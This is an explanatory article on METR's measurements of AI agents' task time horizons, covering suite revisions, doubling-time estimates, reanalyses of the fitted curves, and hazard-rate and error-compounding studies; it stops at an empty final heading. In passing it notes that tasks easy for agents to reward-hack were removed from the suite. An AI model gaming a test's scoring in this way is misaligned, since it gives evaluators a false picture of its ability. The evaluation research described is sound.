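When METR published its first results in March 2025, the best models completed nearly 100% of tasks that took people less than four minutes and under 10% of those that took more than about four hours. Agents have since passed that level. The horizons in the paper range from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3, which METR added that April. The horizon for o1 is 39 minutes.

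Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon had doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. o3 was already well above the long-run trend line, which suggested faster growth. By extending that line, they expected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### The January 2026 suite

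METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to measure the strongest models well. In January 2026 METR released a version with 228 tasks, including 31 of that length, after adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that were easy to reward-hack.

The new suite changed the horizons of models that hadn't themselves changed.

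| Model | Original suite, minutes (95% interval) | January 2026 suite, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

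When METR changed its tasks and testing software, GPT-5's horizon rose from two hours and 18 minutes to more than three and a half hours. Estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. METR attributes most of the changes to the different tasks and to chance, and a smaller part to the new software. It thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A new selection of tasks can therefore change the doubling time by about a fifth, even if the selection is an improvement.

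Adding more long tasks narrowed the intervals. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

### Running out of difficult tasks

The improvement didn't last long. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. To estimate a 50% horizon well, evaluators need tasks both shorter and longer than it, including many that the agent fails. When an agent succeeds on most of the longest tasks available, the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

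METR's fitting program mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. This inflated the 50% horizons of strong agents. Most of a strong agent's results are on tasks shorter than its horizon, where it usually succeeds, and a flatter curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed the penalty in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models dropped by up to 20%.

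A few tasks could have an even larger effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving out the public tasks changed most models' horizons by no more than 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, however, METR found that doing so cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench tasks. In one, the model must turn GPT-2 into an effective chatbot, which Opus 4.5 had never managed and Opus 4.6 did on every run. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this kind of optimisation work elsewhere, so METR considers the scores legitimate.

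Errors in human times also have more influence at the long end of the task suite. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest labels probably include many that are shorter than labeled, which would inflate the best models' horizons. One attempt to correct for this suggests these horizons should be about 30% shorter, although METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Ignoring failed human attempts biases horizons in the opposite direction, so it isn't clear whether they are too long or too short overall.

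In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing task suite. A horizon above that point might show that a model was very capable, but small differences between models' horizons meant little.

### The November 2026 update

Using the harder tasks added in November, Kinniment and colleagues report that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers can be checked, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

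A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, roughly half the 207 days in the original study. It falls between the January suite's two estimates, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so it is consistent with continued fast growth but doesn't establish a further acceleration. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, but it was about seven. Four months is close to the later estimate for models released since 2023.

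Dividing 27 hours by Opus 4.6's 12 hours also doesn't measure progress reliably, because the tasks are different. January's revision alone had changed GPT-5's result by 55%. Comparisons with forecasts have the same problem. In January, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. The 27-hour result is close to her January guess, but that guess was for the older suite, on which the newest models might have scored higher or lower.

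If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month, in about nine and a half months. That would be in the second half of 2027, earlier than the range Kwa and colleagues gave in their main forecast. The calculation also assumes that human times remain meaningful for tasks that hardly anyone has been timed doing.

METR also tested work that needs more judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ratings like these are harder to turn into a success curve than the results of a program that checks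 code, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

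## What reanalyses say about the curve's shape

METR publishes its run results and curve-fitting code, so others can fit different curves to the same data. These reanalyses largely agree on how fast agents have improved, but their estimates of the best agents' time horizons differ by a factor of about 1.5 at a 50% success rate and by much more at 80%.

### Fourteen tasks

In December 2025 a critic pointed out how few tasks lay behind that year's most quoted results. The leading models' horizons had risen from about one hour to more than four, but the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours. Having so few tasks could distort the fitted curve, as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR first published its chart. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of well over an hour, but METR's estimate was 59 minutes. The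 model had failed every task of two to four hours, and a logistic curve can't drop that sharply, so the best fit underestimated its success on the shorter tasks and overestimated it on the longer ones.

Success rates from so few tasks are very uncertain. A rough 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of tasks. For an agent that completes seven of 14 tasks, this gives 50% plus or minus 26 percentage points, or 24% to 76%. Running each task eight times helps less than one might expect. If all 112 runs were independent, the margin would shrink to nine points. But Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a given task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent and the fitted success rates were right. Most of the extra runs therefore add little.

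Eight of the 14 tasks took one to two hours, and six took two to four. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, puts the success rate between 29% and 85% for the shorter tasks and between 0% and 39% for the longer ones. These ranges overlap, so the collapse after two hours may be partly luck. It may also reflect the task mix, since most of the six longer tasks were cybersecurity contests, a skill the critic suspected Anthropic of being cautious about. METR's curve for this model implies success rates of roughly 39% at 90 minutes and 24% at three hours, both inside the intervals.

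The critic also argued that the exponential trend was close to automatic. The critic recovered nearly the same trend using only each model's overall score, the task lengths and one assumed slope. For example, suppose a suite's tasks are spread evenly over ten doublings of human time, from one minute to about 17 hours, and each agent mostly succeeds below some length and fails above it. An agent that completes 60% of the suite has a horizon six doublings above one minute, or 64 minutes. One that completes 70% has a horizon of 128 minutes. Each ten-point gain in accuracy doubles the horizon, so steady gains in accuracy appear as exponential growth in the horizon.

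A METR employee replied that this was roughly right and that the logistic curve therefore wasn't responsible for the trend. The trend arises because task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, raw scores have risen at a fairly steady rate, and models consistently do worse on longer tasks. When the employee fitted a deliberately crude straight line instead of the curve, growth was still exponential, though some error bars became huge. Another reader estimated success at each length only from tasks of similar length, which gave wider intervals and a similar trend.

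The critic came to accept that the choice of curve mattered little, but still worried that the suite's topics, which METR lists publicly, match the skills AI companies train for. Refitting the curve can't settle this, because the concern is about which tasks the suite includes. The relevant range has 14 tasks, so if training on similar work helped an agent succeed at one or two more of them, its horizon could lengthen noticeably.

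### Easy failures and long horizons

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tried eleven other ways of fitting the data in a March 2026 note for METR. He did this because METR had mistakenly penalized steep slopes. The penalty had inflated strong models' 50% horizons, shortened those of weak models, whose results are mostly failures on tasks longer than their horizons, and lowered 80% horizons for all models.

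Even without the penalty, occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve. Barry edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the results, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Conversely, METR warned in an earlier note on limitations that its 80% estimate can fall when a model gets better at tasks it completes only 20% of the time, because a single slope describes the whole curve.

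Some of Barry's alternatives make the curve less sensitive to failures on easy tasks. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, on the grounds that people also fail trivial tasks once in every 100 or 200 attempts. Others approach 100% more slowly, penalise large errors less, or follow the data without a fixed formula. Reasonable modelling choices shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and lengthened their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Opus 4.6's horizons changed most because they were closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

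To compare the curves, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted each curve and checked how well it predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. Nguyen and Fithian later repeated the comparison with more measures, and the shared slope did best on 11 of the 12. About 230 tasks are apparently too few to estimate a separate slope for each model without adding more noise than information.

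If all models have the same slope, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is the same for every model, so the two horizons must have the same doubling time. METR's finding that both horizons double at about the same rate is therefore weaker evidence about reliability than it seems.

### Errors in the human times

All these fits treat each task's human time as exact. If a task that takes eight hours is labeled as taking 30 minutes, an agent that fails it appears to have failed a fairly easy task, which flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. Among the longest tasks, labels that are too long inflate the best agents' 50% horizons.

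Nobody can remove the errors from the labels, so Barry estimated their effect by adding more. The method, called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds random errors of increasing size, refits the curve each time and extends the resulting trend back to zero error. If doubling the variance of the errors multiplies a horizon by 1.56, removing the original errors should divide it by 1.56, a cut of 36%. That was the correction for Opus 4.6 with METR's standard curve. The table gives the corrections for four curves, with the uncorrected values calculated from Barry's percentages.

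| Curve fitted to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, uncorrected | 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Weibull (a curve used for survival times) | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

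The correction narrows the range of 50% horizons from 8.4–12 hours to 6.8–7.9 hours, so much of the disagreement between curves may come from how they respond to errors in the labels. The corrected values are still rough, because in Barry's simulations, adding about as much error as the labels already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

In a simpler check, Barry cut every label above eight hours to eight. This reduced recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. So greatly exaggerated labels on a few long tasks can't be the main reason for these horizons.

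### A flat stretch from two to 30 minutes

Each of these logistic curves also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption with

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α measures an agent's ability, β is a slope shared by all agents, *t* is the task's human time and *f* is a smooth function that never decreases. If *f* is a straight line, this is the shared-slope logistic curve. Barry had tried flexible curves without much success, but had fitted a separate one for each model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated a single *f* from 26 agents and 228 tasks, so that every agent's results helped to determine its shape.

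The function is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. One possible cause is the time people spend reading instructions and submitting answers, which lengthens these tasks without necessarily making them harder for an agent.

On METR's chart, a rise in the horizon from three to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. The ability needed for each rise depends on how much *f* increases over that range. *f* barely increases between three and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability is enough for the first rise. The second requires a much larger gain because *f* increases steadily between 30 minutes and five hours. Two agents with horizons of four and 15 minutes therefore have similar success rates at every task length, even though one horizon is almost four times the other.

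To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, hid one group at a time and predicted its results. They tested two models, the one above and one in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. Both predicted the hidden results better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from agents with horizons of two to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of these agents' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest agents, the three curves nearly coincide, so the flat stretch changes the older part of the chart more than the recent part.

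Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the agents' abilities directly, without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart seems to track the agents' general ability on this suite well, even where the number of minutes is wrong.

### Typical tasks and average success

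Tasks of the same length can differ a great deal in difficulty. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) used a model that gives each task its own difficulty, and estimated that one standard deviation of difficulty among tasks of the same length is equivalent to multiplying a task's length by about 4.7. A one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than usual is as hard for an agent as a typical 4.7-hour task, and one that is one standard deviation easier is like a typical 13-minute task.

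Because of this spread, "80% success at one hour" could mean either an 80% chance on a one-hour task of typical difficulty or an 80% average over all one-hour tasks. Suppose one-hour tasks come in three equally common kinds, and an agent succeeds on 99% of the easy ones, 80% of the typical ones and 17% of the hard ones. Its average is only 65%, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. An agent that succeeds on 50% of the typical tasks would succeed on 95% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. The two definitions therefore give the same 50% horizon but different 80% horizons.

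In Moss's model, the 80% horizon for typical tasks was about ten or more times as long as the one for the average over all tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. The average is more useful because someone handing over a job usually doesn't know whether it is easy or hard for its length. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

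The accusation against METR is probably wrong, though the two definitions do differ. METR fits its curve to results from both easy and hard tasks, so the spread in difficulty already flattens the curve and shortens its 80% horizon. A co-author of the original study made this point in reply, and Moss agreed that METR's method doesn't measure success on typical tasks. Barry had built a similar model that also averages over easy and hard tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. Barry suspected that Moss had overstated the spread by counting errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

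Nguyen and Fithian's more elaborate model also averages over the spread, and for the strongest agents it gives almost the same curve as the shared-slope logistic, which is further evidence against a tenfold error. But competent analysts using similar methods on METR's data have produced 80% horizons that differ by more than a factor of ten, so the published 80% figures deserve much less trust than the 50% ones.

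*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the slope of a curve fitted across different tasks can't establish whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, because differences between the tasks can also affect the slope.

### What the choice of curve changes

Growth is rapid in every refit. Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), which matches METR's own estimate for the same suite. Doubling times are stable because the horizons cover such a wide range. On the January suite, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released 35 months later, had one of 12 hours. That is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. If the correct figure for Opus 4.6 is 7.6 hours, which is more than a third lower, there were seven doublings, or one every five months, and the doubling time is less than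 a tenth longer.

It is harder to tell whether growth is speeding up. Moss fitted four patterns of growth in ability to the data up to December 2025. One is steady growth, which makes horizons grow exponentially, two can accelerate, and one levels off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. With steady growth, agents reach a 50% horizon of one working month around September 2028, and with one of the accelerating patterns they reach it in November 2027. With the pattern that levels off, they almost never reach it. METR had found that exponential growth fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but that comparison didn't include Moss's accelerating patterns or the later models.

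Errors in the human times could also create or hide an acceleration if they affect long tasks differently from short ones. METR's economist Tom Cunningham raised this concern because most of the longest tasks have estimated times. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR's more skilled contractors may have attempted the harder tasks, a related bias that the public data can't rule out. If so, the human times for long tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and recent progress would be faster than the chart suggests.

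Estimates of a leading model's exact horizon, small differences between leading models and performance on tasks longer than those in the suite all depend heavily on the fit. A co-author of the original study says it matters little whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours. If it flattens again, as it did between two and 30 minutes, horizons could rise sharply with little change in ability.

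### How to check a published curve

A chart should show the observed success rate in each time bucket beside the fitted line, with the number of tasks and an interval. The interval should be based on the number of tasks, not the number of runs, because repeated runs of the same task give such similar results. Nguyen and Fithian's plots of observed rates are a good example, except that their error bars treat the runs as independent and are therefore too narrow. METR's results page plots every task as a point, coloured by success rate, so readers can see where there are few tasks.

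Raw counts can be more informative than a horizon when an agent can complete nearly all the tasks in a suite. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 completed 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. If "reliably" means on every run, and METR made six runs per task, its average success rate on the 19 was between 30% and 65%. This range includes 50%, so the imprecision of the fitted horizon is unsurprising.

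The line should also change, for example from solid to dashed, where it extends beyond the task lengths tested. The upper limit for Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. Estimating horizons at high success rates requires similar extrapolation, even on short tasks. METR estimates in its note on limitations that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in every time bucket. If 2% of those tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

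Nguyen and Fithian skip the conversion to horizons and plot each agent's estimated success rate at seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the agent's release date. The lines for four-minute and 15-minute tasks nearly overlap, which makes the flat stretch easy to see.

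## Why success falls as tasks get longer

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. Early mistakes can lead to later ones unless the agent notices and corrects them. The work may also be harder, since a day-long task often requires things that no ten-minute task does, such as remembering a decision made hours earlier. Any of these explanations would account for the falling success rate, so researchers have looked for other evidence to tell them apart.

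They compare the explanations using the hazard, which is the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task if it hasn't failed already. For success curves, the length of a stretch is the time a human would take to do it. The hazard may stay constant, rise or fall as the agent gets further into a task.

### A constant hazard

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard for each minute a person would need. Success then declines exponentially, as a radioactive substance decays:

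S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here *S(t)* is the chance of completing a task that takes humans time *t*, and *h* is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes completes 84% of 15-minute tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about 19 minutes. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

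A constant hazard would arise if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one failed the whole task. The subtasks can differ in length, as long as an hour of human work carries the same risk whether it consists of one subtask or six. Mistakes that the agent repairs don't count, so a constant hazard is a constant rate of unrepaired mistakes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the agents of the time were bad at recovering from mistakes.

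Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter fewer. Under an exponential model, every agent's 50% horizon would be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues put the ratio at four to six. METR calculates both horizons from a logistic curve, which affects the ratio, but the difference suggests that real success curves are flatter than exponential ones.

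Even a good fit wouldn't have shown how failures happen. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to AI models' results on a set of mathematical programming problems. The two curves gave nearly the same ranking of models and similar horizons, even though they imply different failure processes.

### A falling hazard

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. He had been persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

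S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The extra number *k*, called the shape parameter, describes how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is less than 1, and rises if *k* is more than 1. Each time the agent's progress through a task doubles, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(k − 1), so it drops by about a quarter when *k* is 0.6 and doubles when *k* is 2.

Hamilton's estimates of the shape parameter were below 1 for every model. They were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout a task, but their shape parameters hadn't moved towards the human value.

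The curve's shape matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. The table compares four curves with a 50% horizon of one hour. The last is the logistic curve from the earlier worked example.

| Curve | 15-minute tasks | Four-hour tasks | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 84% | 6% | 19 minutes | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 9 minutes | 3 seconds |
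| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 66% | 31% | 3 minutes | under 0.1 seconds |
| Logistic, as METR fits it | 77% | 23% | 12 minutes | 18 seconds |

Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fitted METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead. Yet Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon, the task length at which it predicts 99% success, is only a twentieth of the logistic's. The present data are not enough to choose between the curves, so the horizon is least certain at the level of reliability that much useful work requires.

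Taken literally, the human figure of 0.37 means that people who get through the first part of a task seldom fail later. Ord had already noticed in 2025 that human success falls unusually slowly. METR's baseliners succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard, the second figure would be 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, because it halves the success rate at each doubling of length instead of squaring it, so the discrepancy is larger than he thought.)

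People may be better than agents at catching their own errors, which could explain why the human curve is flatter. But the human curve also pools people of different ability, and some of them gave up early because another task paid better. Both of these would flatten the curve even if no one's chance of failing at any given moment fell during a task.

### Why the curve can't settle it

Pooling causes the same problem for agents, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks in a test suite are hard and half are easy. The agent has a constant hazard on both kinds, with a half-life of 15 minutes on the hard tasks and 240 minutes on the easy ones.

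| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 60 minutes | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 240 minutes | almost 0% | 50% | 25% |

The hazard is constant on each task, but it appears to fall steeply in the averages across tasks. The agent seems to have a 27% chance of failing in the first 15 minutes, about 15% in each of the next three 15-minute periods, and about 5% in each one after that. Hard tasks account for most of the early drop in average success, and by 60 minutes nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the first and last averages has a shape parameter of about 0.53, a little below Hamilton's range for leading models.

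Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote to his 2025 essay but didn't return to it in his later post. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao worked out the extent of the problem. In Zhao's model, all tasks share one hazard pattern, scaled up for hard tasks and down for easy ones. Mixing such tasks can only make the fitted shape lower than the true one, so a fitted shape of 0.6 could come from tasks on which the hazard falls, stays constant or rises.

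The same applies to METR's logistic curves. When the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for most models in the original study, either a mixture of constant hazards or a mixture of rising hazards can produce the curve exactly. More data of the same kind would make the estimated curve more precise but wouldn't show which mixture produced it.

### Running the same task twice

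Repeated runs of the same tasks show how much of the variation in success comes from differences between tasks. The more often the runs agree, the larger that share is. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. If it has an independent 50% chance of success on every run of every task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always completes the same half of the tasks and never completes the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time.

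Zhao used this to test whether the hazard within a task is constant. If it is, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long, because squaring 0.5^(t/h) gives 0.5^(2t/h). This is true for every half-life, so it is also true for a mixture of half-lives. In the example above, two runs would both succeed on 36% of one-hour tasks, which is also the single-run success rate for two-hour tasks. The horizon for two successes in two runs should therefore be half the ordinary horizon. In general, the horizon shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/k), which is less than 2 if the hazard rises during a task and more than 2 if it falls.

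Zhao applied the test to METR's records of individual runs, from both the original suite and the January 2026 version. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the falling side. The intervals for the five leading models in the original data lay entirely on the rising side, even when Zhao compared only runs from batches started at different times. GPT-5's horizon, for example, shrank by a factor of only about 1.2.

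The January data are less clear. When Zhao used all the tasks, the intervals for nine of the ten leading models indicated a rising hazard. When Zhao used only tasks whose human times METR had measured, none of the ten did, and none of the six that could be tested did with only estimated times. Smaller samples make intervals wider, but the estimates also moved toward a constant hazard, which corresponds to a 1/k of 1. The median 1/k across all eligible models was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with measured times and 0.98 with estimated times, though the last figure covers fewer models. Errors in the human times or differences between the two sets of tasks might explain the shift, but Zhao couldn't establish either.

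The test also relies on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task must be independent. A faulty server that spoiled several runs at once would make them agree and could make a constant hazard look like a rising one.
- The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks.
- METR's choice of which tasks to run again must not depend on how earlier runs turned out.
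- The single-run success curve must be logistic.

Even if these assumptions hold, calling the result a hazard within a task also assumes that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours. METR never tests the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, a rising hazard means only that tasks get harder for agents faster than the time humans need increases, perhaps because long tasks contain harder work.

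Repeated runs thus remove the main support for Ord's revised view that hazards fall. They favour a rising hazard for some leading models, but that result depends on how METR obtained the human times, which is a good reason not to treat it as established.

### Making one task longer

Experimenters can avoid comparing different tasks by lengthening a single one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) does this with a task made of easy steps. Models were given a dictionary that paired many common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge it needed and was told what to do at each step, so the experiment tested only whether it could keep carrying out the steps without making a mistake.

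If every step has the same chance *p* of success, errors are independent and the model never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate *s* is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

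The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, so they did worse than a constant error rate would predict. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without an error.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. Even with an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more errors the history contained, the lower the accuracy. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 handled a long, error-free history almost perfectly, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest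 it happens because language models learn to continue text plausibly, and more errors are a plausible continuation of a text full of errors.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3's thinking models, which reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every previous answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing earlier turns helped the non-thinking models, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

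In another test, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. Without written reasoning, none of the models got beyond six steps with at least 80% accuracy. With it, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If its error rate were constant, GPT-5 would be making about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

These results show that errors can compound, at a rate that depends heavily on the model. They don't measure recovery, because the scoring counts a run as failed after its first mistake. In practice, a coding agent can break something, fix it ten minutes later and still succeed.

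### Scoring each part of a step

A single pass or fail also doesn't show which part of the work went wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested the parts separately by giving Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, 20 ledgers of 400 records each. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. If the code had appeared earlier, it had to report a duplicate instead.

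The model's error rates were quite different for the three kinds of work. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Its error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step, although the data don't rule out a modest rise. Its error rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, and repeating the experiment on another machine gave similar results.

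Errors seem to rise because the later steps are harder, even though they look the same, and not because the model gets worse at the same work. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The extra errors came from duplicates of much older codes, which could occur only late in the ledger, and from false alarms. The model wrongly reported a new code as a duplicate once in the first half and 39 times in the second, when there were many more codes to confuse it with. Serval's design can't separate the effects of the number of codes, the length of the text and the number of steps, because all three grew together.

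Serval also tested recovery by secretly adding 10 to the model's count partway through. In all 20 ledgers, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with the correct previous count, the model always returned to the right number within two steps.

In a harder version, putting a block of irrelevant text before each message made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 ledgers over 200 steps. The count never went wrong when each message also included the correct previous count. A single reminder after the first error corrected the count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 ledgers, but in four of those the count later went wrong again.

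The model could use correct information but didn't detect the error by itself. Agents writing software often get such information from outside, for example when a test fails, so their mistakes may be less permanent than the model's miscounting. In Serval's experiment, however, the reminders came from a program that always had the right answer, and few real tasks have such a program.

Qwen3-8B is also far weaker than the leading agents of late 2026. After step 173, the hazard for recognising duplicates was 1.3% per step for the 8B model but only about 0.05% for the 32B model in the same family. Since thinking removed self-conditioning in the other study, we can infer little about current agents from these error rates. The experiments are more useful for showing that a rising hazard can have different causes, which need different remedies.

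### When longer tasks are harder in kind

Tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for agents. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, grouped by human time into four buckets from under five minutes to over two hours. Each bucket had equal numbers of software, web research and document tasks, and scores included partial credit for completed subtasks. The average software score fell from 0.90 in the shortest bucket to 0.44 in the longest, while the average document processing score barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71.

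No single hazard per human minute can explain both results. Khanal and colleagues found that human time and the number of steps an agent needs diverge in some fields, which is likely one reason. One short document task was to convert a table from one file format to another, and a very long one was to merge five specifications and resolve their contradictions. Reading five specifications takes a person a long time but an agent very little. Because the scores include partial credit, the share of document tasks fully completed could still have fallen more than the average score suggests.

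METR's own suite has a similar irregularity. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so the extra minutes can't each carry the same risk of failure. If they did, an agent with a half-life of 15 minutes would complete 91% of two-minute tasks and only 25% of 30-minute tasks.

METR's repeated runs also suggest that many failures aren't random slips. On most tasks, a given agent either succeeds in every run or fails in every run. If occasional careless errors were the usual cause of failure, a second attempt would often succeed. An agent that always fails a task probably lacks some ability or piece of knowledge, so more care at each step wouldn't help much. Long tasks may be more likely to require at least one thing the agent can't do or doesn't know, which would produce the same falling curve as a chain of random errors.

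### Succeeding every time

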